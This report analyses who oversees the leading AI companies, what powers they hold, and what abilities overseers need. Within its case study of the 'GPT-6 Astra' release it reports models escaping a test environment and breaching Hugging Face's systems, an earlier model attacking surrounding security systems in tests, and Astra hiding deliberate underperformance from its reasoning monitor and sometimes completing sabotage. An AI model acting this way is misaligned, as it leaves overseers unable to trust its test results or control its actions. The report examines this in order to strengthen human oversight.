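# What to require of the people who oversee advanced AI companies, and how to judge whether they have it

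## Who oversees the leading AI companies, and with what powers

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their managers and staff make most day-to-day decisions, such as what to train, how to test it and when to sell access. A much smaller group of people has formal power to check or replace those managers. This report calls them overseers, and they include company directors, trustees who elect directors, and members of safety committees.

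A decision to train, release or halt a very capable system can affect people who own no shares in the company and have never used its products. OpenAI and Anthropic have built unusual structures to give overseers a say in such decisions, and both structures changed between October 2025 and the end of 2026. Much depends on who the overseers are. In Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

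### The basic terms

A company's board of directors, which shareholders normally elect, holds final legal authority over the company. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. But most directors have other jobs, meet a few times a year and depend on management for nearly everything they know about the business. To deal with a subject in more depth, a board sets up a small committee of its own members with a defined task, such as checking the accounts or setting pay. Some committees only advise the full board, while others can make binding decisions.

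An independent director does not work for the company and has no tie to it that could sway a vote. Often the board itself decides who qualifies. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, for example, requires a majority of the directors of OpenAI's commercial company to be independent, and leaves that same board to determine whether a director has a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement.

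A controlling shareholder has enough votes to decide board elections by itself. A shareholder's voting power can differ from its financial stake, because a company can issue one class of shares with many votes and another with none. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's commercial company but appoints all of that company's directors.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, but have wide latitude in how they do so. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both PBCs. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), PBC status lets directors balance the public interest against shareholder value but does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders. Anthropic gave this limited accountability as its reason for adding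 a trust.

An overseer's competence is the knowledge and skill to understand the decisions that come before them and to act on them. Judgement is the ability to decide well when evidence is incomplete, experts disagree and time is short. Independence is freedom from financial, career or personal ties that would give the overseer something to lose by opposing management.

Independence in this sense requires more than the legal label. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who recently joined OpenAI's boards, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, sees a possible conflict of interest in this. Career ties are harder to spot because they may appear only later. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee of Anthropic's trust in January 2026 and left in August to become the company's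 chief global affairs officer, Anthropic announced. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But an outsider who checked only his financial stake that spring would have found none, and the check would not have covered future employment at the company.

### OpenAI

OpenAI consists of the nonprofit Foundation and a commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the AI systems. This arrangement dates from a restructuring in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets and the public that a charity serves. Each obtained commitments in return for not objecting. California's are in the signed memorandum. A day later, the Delaware Department of Justice announced a largely matching list in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*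 (2025).

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board alone appoints the commercial company's directors, and it can also remove them. These rights come with a special class of shares, Class N, and last as long as the Foundation keeps those shares. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up. It must warn California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to any change in the company's charter that would end its sole right to appoint directors. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

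The weak point is that the two boards have had almost the same members, so directors who sit on both supervise themselves. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported only one exception, Zico Kolter. Both states had foreseen the problem and required a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. Later in September, weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend). He attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

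Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board, the body with the most direct power over AI systems. Christiano has also joined it. The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the commercial company, but he may attend all meetings of that company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors. The SSC reviews how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the SSC what the California Attorney General and OpenAI call an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

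The SSC can also require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting the release of a model, even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee therefore does not have to show that anyone has broken a rule. It can stop a release because its members think it unwise, so the value of this power depends on their judgment.

A further clause requires the commercial company's board, on safety and security matters, to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of a PBC's directors, who must balance the two. The rule's scope is unclear. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has neither published the contract with the SSC nor explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. A release plainly falls within the committee's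 authority, but outsiders cannot tell whether a training run or an internal test needs its approval.

OpenAI decides whether a model is safe enough to release under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate makes the final decision, as Stokel-Walker describes. Management therefore decides whether to release a model, though the SSC can stop the deployment. In September 2026 the framework's text still dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, and did not mention this power. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the document.

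There is some evidence that the SSC's power to delay releases works in practice. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for information or more data had held up a release on many other occasions, and he reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony as an encouraging sign but notes that the reasons and dates are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee caught a real danger or only asked for late paperwork.

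### Anthropic

Anthropic is a single company with a trust that elects most of its board. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes directors' duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic has not announced a rule like OpenAI's, which excludes shareholders' interests when safety is at stake.

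Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is designed to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. It holds a special class of shares, Class T, which earns no money and lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the trust began with one seat of five and was to gain a second and a third as time passed or the company raised more money. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees recently became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board.

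In late October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah (the chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth seat, Cuéllar's, was empty. The trust picks its own new members, though the company's founders helped choose the first ones.

The trust's power has several limits. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* points out; they can only change the directors, who can. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that filling one of the trust's seats requires extra approval. Without that approval, the trust could freely fill only three of the seven seats, one short of a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees,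 acting together, to overrule the trust. Few outsiders could sue if the trust failed in its task. Sharma reports that shareholders can enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year and keep holding them throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the founders' own vehicle have separate enforcement rights.

That vehicle is Founder LLC, whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. It holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to cast the share's votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and public investors share the other 49.9%. The founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chair of its board.

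The trust's hold over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*. The same story lists Narasimhan and Chris Liddell as the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, and Reed Hastings as the lead independent director. The safety and risk committee helps oversee the safety and security of models, but Anthropic has not announced that the committee can halt a release, as the SSC can.

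Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic assesses risk in documents called Risk Reports. According to Sharma, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that follow from it. They need explicit approval of the report from both the board and the LTBT only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose the danger and Anthropic's adds relatively little.

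The exception covers a case where commercial pressure could easily distort the reasoning, because every company in a race can say that its rivals have already reached that point. It doesn't cover the case where management wrongly argues that its own safeguards are good enough. In that case the trustees can advise, which Anthropic describes as part of their role in critical decisions, and they can replace directors afterwards. But electing new directors who then overrule or replace the chief executive is a slow way to stop a model that is about to be released. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that management defer to the board on such a release.

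### Google, Meta and xAI

The three other companies have conventional boards, and founders hold the decisive votes. At the start of 2026, Larry Page and Sergey Brin held slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg held about three fifths at Meta, in both cases through shares that carry ten votes each. The main change of 2026 came at xAI, which SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed early in the year. SpaceX then sold shares to the public in an offering that concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. None of the three has announced an outside body that elects directors or can halt a release. Their directors can vote against the founders, who can then vote them out. Other shareholders have even less leverage. Meta resisted activists who raised children's safety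 at its annual meetings for years, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter.

The table gives the main bodies and the members whom the companies or press reports had named by November 2026.

| Company | Body or person | Main power | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Foundation board | Appoints and removes the commercial company's directors | Bret Taylor (chair), Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano, David Vélez, Robin Vince and others |
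| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Approves safety and security actions; can halt a release | Zico Kolter (chair), Paul Christiano and others |
| OpenAI | Chief executive | Takes the final release decision under the Preparedness Framework | Sam Altman |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors; must approve some Risk Reports | Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs; one vacancy |
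| Anthropic | Board of directors | Appoints and dismisses the chief executive; must approve some Risk Reports | Daniela Amodei (chair), Dario Amodei, Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, Yasmin Razavi |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Helps to oversee model safety and security | Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan |
| Anthropic | Founder LLC | Casts 50.1% of general votes; decisive for the other three directors | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah |
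| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Take the final decision on most Risk Reports | Dario Amodei (chief executive) |
| Google, Meta, xAI | Conventional boards | Appoint and dismiss the chief executive, subject to the founders' votes | Decisive votes: Larry Page and Sergey Brin; Mark Zuckerberg; Elon Musk |

### Power and the ability to use it

All of these are formal powers. An overseer can hold them without being able to use them well, and a capable overseer can lack them.

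OpenAI's earlier board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. The SSC in 2026 has a different potential weakness, which is that it may lack the time and staff to use its powers. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that the test need not stop. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC. A right to halt releases is of little use to a committee that hears of a danger too late or cannot follow the technical explanation. This danger also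 arose during testing, where it is unclear how much authority the committee has.

Overseers can also have the expertise but lack the power to act on it, which is easier to overlook. A trustee at Anthropic might understand a new model's dangers better than anyone in management, yet would have a vote on its release only if the company's case rested on a comparison with its rivals. A director of a founder-controlled company might argue well for a delay and lose the seat for it. Choosing better candidates would not fix either problem, because the positions themselves carry too little power.

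Charters, contracts and memoranda can settle who holds a power, and outsiders can check much of that by reading them. Outsiders can learn far less from these documents about the ability of the people who hold it. The California memorandum is among the most detailed agreements any AI company has signed about its own oversight. Its one training requirement is that directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards take a yearly course on their legal duties to each. The course does not have to cover AI, and Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, do not have to take it.

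## Deriving the criteria from the decisions overseers must make

Charters and contracts don't specify what an overseer should know and be able to do, so the people who appoint overseers have to decide for themselves. They often describe an ideal biography, such as an eminent scientist, a former minister or someone who has run a large company. A biography is easy to check, but it describes experience in other jobs. In 2018 the directors of Boeing, the aircraft manufacturer, included a former airline chief executive, a retired admiral and the head of an electricity company that runs nuclear plants. They seemed well prepared to oversee a dangerous product. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft then crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, and shareholders accused the board of having no system for overseeing safety.

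Job analysis, a standard method in personnel selection, starts from the work. The analyst lists the decisions that the post-holder must make and records, for each one, what evidence the post-holder receives, who prepared it, how much time there is to decide, and the consequences of each kind of mistake. The requirements are the knowledge and traits that would help a person avoid those mistakes. A requirement is a minimum if lacking it could spoil a decision however strong the candidate is otherwise. The others are desirable.

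A committee also has to distinguish what every member needs from what one member can supply to the rest. One lawyer can tell the other members when a report to the authorities is due, but each member needs their own willingness to vote against the chief executive.

OpenAI's SSC has divided knowledge in this way. When OpenAI made it an independent committee in 2024, its members were Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning; Adam D'Angelo, a technology chief executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together they covered AI, business, security and law, but only Kolter worked in AI research. If he misread a test result or missed a meeting, the others might not have noticed a technical problem.

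Job analysts normally interview or observe many people who do the job. The leading AI companies have had few overseers, and they make their hardest decisions rarely and mostly in private. An analysis of their job therefore has to rely on the companies' published procedures and on what became public in 2026.

### Releasing a model that may have crossed a danger threshold

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier argue in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that the release of a model is a decisive moment for preventing harm, because the company can still find a flaw and stop the release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, but management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without them. People who answer to management have therefore prepared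 nearly all the evidence by the time the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) looks at a release.

The committee may have weeks or only days to consider it. Letting a dangerous model through could cause what the framework calls severe harm: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the committee blocks a safe model, the company loses revenue and ground to its rivals, and users lose a useful tool. The losses from delay are visible at once, while the harm from a release may come months later or never, so members need to resist constant pressure to approve releases. They also need to understand what a danger threshold means and why a test can miss an ability the model has. OpenAI itself treats any single round of testing as showing the least a model can do.

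### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced this decision with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of results. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

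On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the designation, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning, and initially let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

What the SSC saw and asked is not public. But OpenAI published much of management's evidence, and a competent member would have had to ask at least these questions about it:

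1. Has the company met its own condition for carrying on? At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text describes safeguards in detail only for the lower level, High, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. In August 2026 it paused some work on Astra and continued other work under stricter controls, with the update still to come. A member should have asked to see the Critical standard in writing, and to know who approved it and when.

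2. Had the model practised for the safety tests? OpenAI was alert to this problem when it measured Astra's hacking ability. Astra scored 100% on a public test, so staff built a new one from 20 recently disclosed flaws in case the model had already seen the answers. The same doubt applies to tests of good behaviour. OpenAI clarified which of those it had constructed after training only on 9 September, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

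3. How much does a clean result prove? OpenAI set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). A hundred clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 3%. Even that assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not recognise them as tests. The 9 September changes added the caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

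4. What happens when an attacker keeps trying? Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further defences behind the model's own refusals. The member's task is to ask how well all the layers work together against a persistent attacker.

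5. Which result argues most strongly against release? OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra disclosed that the model had become harder to monitor. One of the company's safeguards is software that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to evade this software, it could hide that it was deliberately underperforming, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that it had mostly seen this under instruction, and that Astra broke rules less often than Sol overall. A member should still have asked what would stop the model if the monitoring failed.

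6. What did outsiders find? In August OpenAI promised tests by government agencies and AI safety organisations. The committee should have heard their results from them directly before release.

7. What would make the company withdraw the model? OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets its legal duties, requires staff to record foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A member should have asked for that list and for the name of the person watching for those conditions.

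The limited release was a sensible middle course between approval and refusal, and overseers should look for such options. But limiting access mainly reduces the danger from malicious users. OpenAI named a second danger, that the model itself takes harmful actions nobody asked for. This can happen with an honest customer or inside the company, so a member should not have accepted restricted access as an answer to both dangers.

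Several of these questions require someone on the committee who can tell a good answer from a poor one, though most do not require the skill to build a model.

### Halting a training run after an incident

Staff have to make the first decision to stop, because a committee cannot meet fast enough. Under a new rule that OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

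Overseers come in afterwards, when the company has to decide how much else to stop and when to restart. Their evidence is an incident report that is still being revised, often by the teams whose controls failed. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and restarted it once new security requirements were in place.

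An unnecessary halt wastes time and money. OpenAI reported great cost and delays from its new security work, and estimated that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing being monitored. But a halt rarely destroys finished work, because engineers regularly save copies of a model during training. Failing to halt when necessary can let a system do irreversible damage outside the company.

Members therefore need to be reachable at short notice and willing to act on a suspicion. They should also apply the 30-minute rule's burden of proof to the restart, when commercial pressure is greatest and people are less alarmed. Someone on the committee has to be able to judge whether the repair addresses the cause of the incident and whether anyone outside the repair team has checked it.

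### Accepting or rejecting management's risk report

A risk report is a long argument that a danger is acceptably small. The company's own staff write it, and overseers may have several weeks to read it. Anthropic's board and trustees have to approve a report only when it relies heavily on a comparison with rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows such comparisons. If a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor.

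To check these conditions, an overseer has to find out whether the rival has released such a system or management is only predicting that it will, and whether anyone measured the added risk. An overseer who knows the industry only through management's briefings cannot answer either question.

Wrongly accepting a report does lasting damage, because companies reuse their arguments. OpenAI expects most releases to need few safeguards beyond those already in place for earlier ones, so a mistake in one report can carry over to the next. Rejecting a sound report causes delay and, if it happens often, may teach staff to leave out weaknesses they would otherwise have admitted. A member making this decision needs patience in reading, basic statistics and the ability to find the one assumption on which the rest of the argument depends. The member must also be able to send back a colleague's careful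 work without treating its author as dishonest.

### Telling the authorities and the public about a failure

In the first days after a failure, the facts are incomplete and the people gathering them may be responsible for the failure. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's response teams investigate an incident while the company works out whether the law requires a report. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

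For its legal duties, OpenAI counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a far lower threshold than the one for severe harm in its Preparedness Framework. An SSC member who knows only the higher threshold could dismiss as minor something that the company may have to report. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee these risks for European purposes, so the SSC needs to know what those directors have been told.

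A company that discloses a problem too early can spread false information or reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Waiting too long leaves victims unable to protect themselves and makes people doubt the company's later announcements. One member with legal knowledge can track the deadlines, but all members need to be willing to disclose more than the law requires when outsiders are in danger, even if this embarrasses the company or exposes it to lawsuits.

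### Replacing the chief executive

Directors receive no routine report to inform this decision. Complaints come from senior staff who may have their own ambitions, and the chief executive controls much of the other information that directors receive. Directors may watch a pattern for months and then have only days to act once the matter leaks.

Keeping the wrong chief executive puts the other four decisions at risk, because at both OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive normally makes the final decision within management. But a badly handled dismissal can leave the chief executive more powerful than before. After Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023, three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Directors therefore need to be able to weigh testimony from people with a stake in the outcome, and to keep secrets. Before they act, they also need a successor, an explanation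 they can give in public and some idea of how staff and investors will respond.

### Asking for what management has not offered

In all five decisions, management or its staff supply most of the evidence. Competence must therefore include noticing what evidence is missing and demanding it. The Boeing case shows how a distinguished board can fail at this.

In September 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over the crashes. The judge, Morgan Zurn, had to take the shareholders' allegations as true at that stage, so her ruling did not establish the facts. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that no rule required management to report safety problems to the directors. They also alleged that the board held its first call about the first crash nearly four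 weeks later, and that attendance was optional. The directors allegedly accepted management's assurances, and the aircraft kept flying until the second crash.

Under Delaware law, directors are liable for failures of oversight only if they act in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system of oversight or by knowingly ignoring its warnings. Zurn held that the allegations could meet even this demanding test. The parties settled later that year for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aerospace, engineering or product safety. That was reasonable, but the board had already included people from aviation and other hazardous industries, and on the shareholders' account the directors' main failure was that they did not ask about safety.

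OpenAI and Anthropic both have a board safety committee, which Boeing lacked. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article, discusses making one mandatory at AI start-ups. A committee guarantees safety a place on the agenda, but its members may still see only what management brings them. Schuett and colleagues conclude that part-time directors need an independent ally inside the company, such as internal auditors.

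OpenAI's own rules offer other sources of information. Staff can request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and any employee can report a suspected violation. A committee member could ask how many had done so before a release, read the full reports instead of management's summary, and speak to the testers without a manager present. Kolter testified that requests for more data delayed releases, which suggests that the SSC takes an active role.

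### Which abilities should count most

People who accept the same list of decisions can still disagree about which abilities matter most. The case for technical understanding is that every other virtue depends on seeing the danger. A brave and public-spirited director who cannot spot the flaw in a safety argument will approve it in good faith. The OpenAI Foundation cited technical judgement as one reason for choosing Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC six days after Astra's release. But expertise and independence can conflict, since many of the people who know these systems best have worked for the companies. Christiano, for example, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021.

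Supporters of crisis experience can point to OpenAI's board in 2023, which lost control within days even though it included a leading AI researcher and people deeply worried about AI risk. Someone who has led an organisation through an emergency will have learned to line up allies and prepare a statement before acting. However, executives often learn in emergencies to protect their company, which may be the wrong instinct when the danger is to outsiders.

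Others would put commitment to the mission first, because an overseer can usually find a respectable reason to give way. A delay hurts the company, while strangers bear most of the risk of going ahead, and only an overseer who cares about those strangers will hold out. But commitment is easy to claim, and it does not settle what to do. Two sincere directors may disagree about whether to slow down for humanity's sake or hurry so that a careful company stays ahead.

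Overseers need public legitimacy for a different reason, which is that the people at risk have no vote. They may be more willing to accept decisions from overseers who represent more than the technology industry. A lack of legitimacy can also end an oversight body before it does any work. Schuett and colleagues recount that Google closed an AI advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Still, a widely trusted committee that does not understand the evidence may only make a bad decision easier to accept.

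Much of this disagreement comes from treating selection as a single score, in which a candidate's strengths can make up for any weakness. Some requirements are minimums that other strengths can't offset. For example, technical brilliance can't make up for never opposing management, nor can courage make up for missing meetings. The appointer should first reject candidates who fall short of any minimum, then weigh the remaining candidates' other strengths against what the board lacks. A board with two alignment researchers and nobody who has handled an emergency should look for someone who has, regardless of which ability matters more in general.

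### The criteria

Published sources support several of the criteria in the table, at least in part. The criteria marked "derived" follow only from the five decisions, and so do all the classifications of criteria as individual or collective and as minimum or desirable. Nobody appears to have tested these classifications on the overseers of AI companies.

| Criterion | Who needs it | Level | Sign that it is absent | Basis |
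|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can follow a technical risk argument and question it | Each member | Minimum | Cannot explain in plain words what the main test measured | Derived |
| Expert knowledge of AI testing, alignment and computer security | The body as a whole | Minimum | Nobody finds a weakness that management had not already pointed out | Schuett and colleagues; OpenAI Foundation |
| Demands information that management has not offered | Each member | Minimum | Minutes record briefings but no requests | Boeing ruling, for the board as a whole; otherwise derived |
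| Puts the company's public purpose first and will oppose management for it | Each member | Minimum | Voices doubts in private but never votes against a proposal or asks for a delay | OpenAI Foundation, on readiness to challenge; otherwise derived |
| Can decide on incomplete evidence | Each member | Minimum | Keeps asking for certainty, or adopts the view of the most confident speaker | Derived |
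| Has time for the work and can be reached in an emergency | Each member | Minimum | Misses urgent calls or arrives without having read the reports | Schuett and colleagues, on the limits of part-time boards; otherwise derived |
| Knows the body's legal powers and the duties to report incidents | The body as a whole | Minimum | Has to ask management's lawyers whether it may halt a release | Derived |
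| Has led an organisation through an emergency | The body as a whole | Desirable | No agreed plan for who decides, who speaks and who takes over | Derived |
| Has standing with people outside the industry | The body as a whole | Desirable | All members come from the same few companies and social circles | Derived |

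## How much technical knowledge an overseer needs

The criteria above require every overseer to be able to follow a technical risk argument, and a few to have expert knowledge. Some people who advise boards would ask for less. Some of them think one or two experts can do the technical work for the rest, while others prefer directors with general experience who know how to use advisers.

### The dispute over experts on the board

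Some people want every overseer to be able to follow technical arguments because they worry about what happens when a company's own staff disagree. Suppose some engineers think the latest model is unsafe and the head of research disagrees. Directors who cannot assess the evidence can only choose whom to believe, and they will tend to believe the person they know best, who is usually the more senior one. On an optimistic estimate, a director who spent 15 hours a week reading papers and training small models could learn enough within a year. But outside directors rarely have that much time. In its 2022 tax return, OpenAI's nonprofit reported that some of its directors worked about three hours a week.

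Supporters of the one-or-two-experts model treat AI like law or accounting. The specialist reads the reports closely and warns the other members, who contribute knowledge of their own fields. OpenAI (2024) had something like this in mind when it appointed Zico Kolter and called him "an invaluable technical director". The arrangement saves the other members' time but makes them depend on the expert to notice problems. Suppose an expert overlooks a serious flaw in 30% of the reports that contain one. Two experts who make their mistakes independently would both overlook it in 9%. If they trained in the same laboratory and share its assumptions, the figure could be close to 30% again. A second expert therefore helps most when they come from a different part of the field.

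*Board Oversight of AI* (2026), by Gesser, Juergens and Regner, three partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, makes the case for general directors with good advisers. They argue that few people have both deep AI expertise and the other qualities a public company needs in a director. Once a board has a designated expert, the other directors may defer to that person, challenge management less and lose their incentive to learn about AI. Experts also tend to come from the technology industry, and may hold investments in AI companies or do business with their suppliers.

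Gesser and colleagues would have directors rely on executives and outside advisers instead, with regular reports and training. Delaware law "fully protects" directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees or carefully chosen experts in matters within those people's competence. The three lawyers still think a company should appoint an expert who would also make an effective director, and that every director needs basic AI literacy.

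They offer no data on how often directors defer to an expert, but legal scholars share the concern. In *Specialist Directors*, Shapira and Nili (2023) warn that adding directors with narrow expertise can create "authority bias", in which colleagues give the specialist's opinion too much weight. They also describe "board washing", in which a company advertises its directors' expertise without changing its behaviour.

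### Companies that use AI and companies that build it

Gesser and colleagues are writing for ordinary companies that use AI. They say very few companies depend on AI so heavily that they need an expert on the board. OpenAI and Anthropic are plainly among those few, so by this standard each needs one. The rest of the lawyers' argument applies only partly to AI developers.

There is a shortage of candidates, though its size is uncertain. *GPT-4, Write a Blog Post About Director Skills and AI* (2024), by the investment research firm MSCI, used an AI model to read the biographies of 24,035 directors of large and medium-sized listed companies around the world. The model classed 2.4% of them as direct AI experts, such as people who had worked in machine learning. About one company in five had such a director, while 97% of boards had someone with financial expertise. In a check of 254 biographies,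 the model classified direct expertise correctly 93% of the time. If that error rate held across the whole group, the model misclassified more directors than it identified as experts.

MSCI also counted only people who already sat on boards, which leaves out most of the researchers an AI company might appoint. A handful of AI companies could probably fill two or three expert seats each. It is much harder to find people who understand the most advanced models and have no ties to the companies that build them.

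Directors who lack technical expertise can rely on management less safely at an AI developer than at a company that buys AI. When a retailer buys an AI system, its chief technology officer can assess another company's product for the board. At OpenAI or Anthropic, the executives who explain a model to the board are responsible for the staff who built it, and they usually want to release it. Delaware law protects directors from liability when they rely on management in good faith, but it doesn't improve the advice they get. A director could approve a dangerous model on that advice and owe no damages.

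Deference is a problem on AI developers' boards too, but leaving the expert off wouldn't remove it. The other directors would still have to trust someone's technical opinion, usually management's. It is better for them to defer to a colleague whose job is to check management, as long as they can question that colleague as well.

An overseer needs only modest technical knowledge. If staff report that a model failed to carry out a cyberattack in a test, an overseer should ask how long the model had, which tools it could use and how hard the testers tried to get the best out of it. The overseer should also ask what score would have led staff to advise against release. If nobody can name one, the test could not have stopped the release, whatever the result. A judge, a doctor or an engineer from another industry could learn to ask such questions in a few weeks.

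Overseers who do not know the field cannot tell when a confident answer is wrong. For example, if the testers say they gave the model suitable tools, only someone who knows the field will realise that better ones came out two months earlier and that attackers already use them. The committee needs at least one member with that knowledge, and preferably two, in case one is absent or mistaken. The other members need to know enough to notice when the experts have not answered the question.

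### Evidence from banks in the 2008 crisis

AI companies have had too few overseers for a statistical study of whether experts make better ones. Banks are the closest comparison, because they too sell complex products that part-time directors struggle to understand, and their failures hurt outsiders. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 tested hundreds of bank boards at once, so researchers could compare directors' backgrounds with how their banks fared.

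*Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009) studies the supervisory boards of Germany's largest banks. These boards monitor the managers but do not run the business. *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010) and *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?* (Fernandes and Fich, 2009) study banks in the United States. The table compares boards that differ by one standard deviation in expertise, roughly the gap between an average board and one that has more expertise than five out of six boards.

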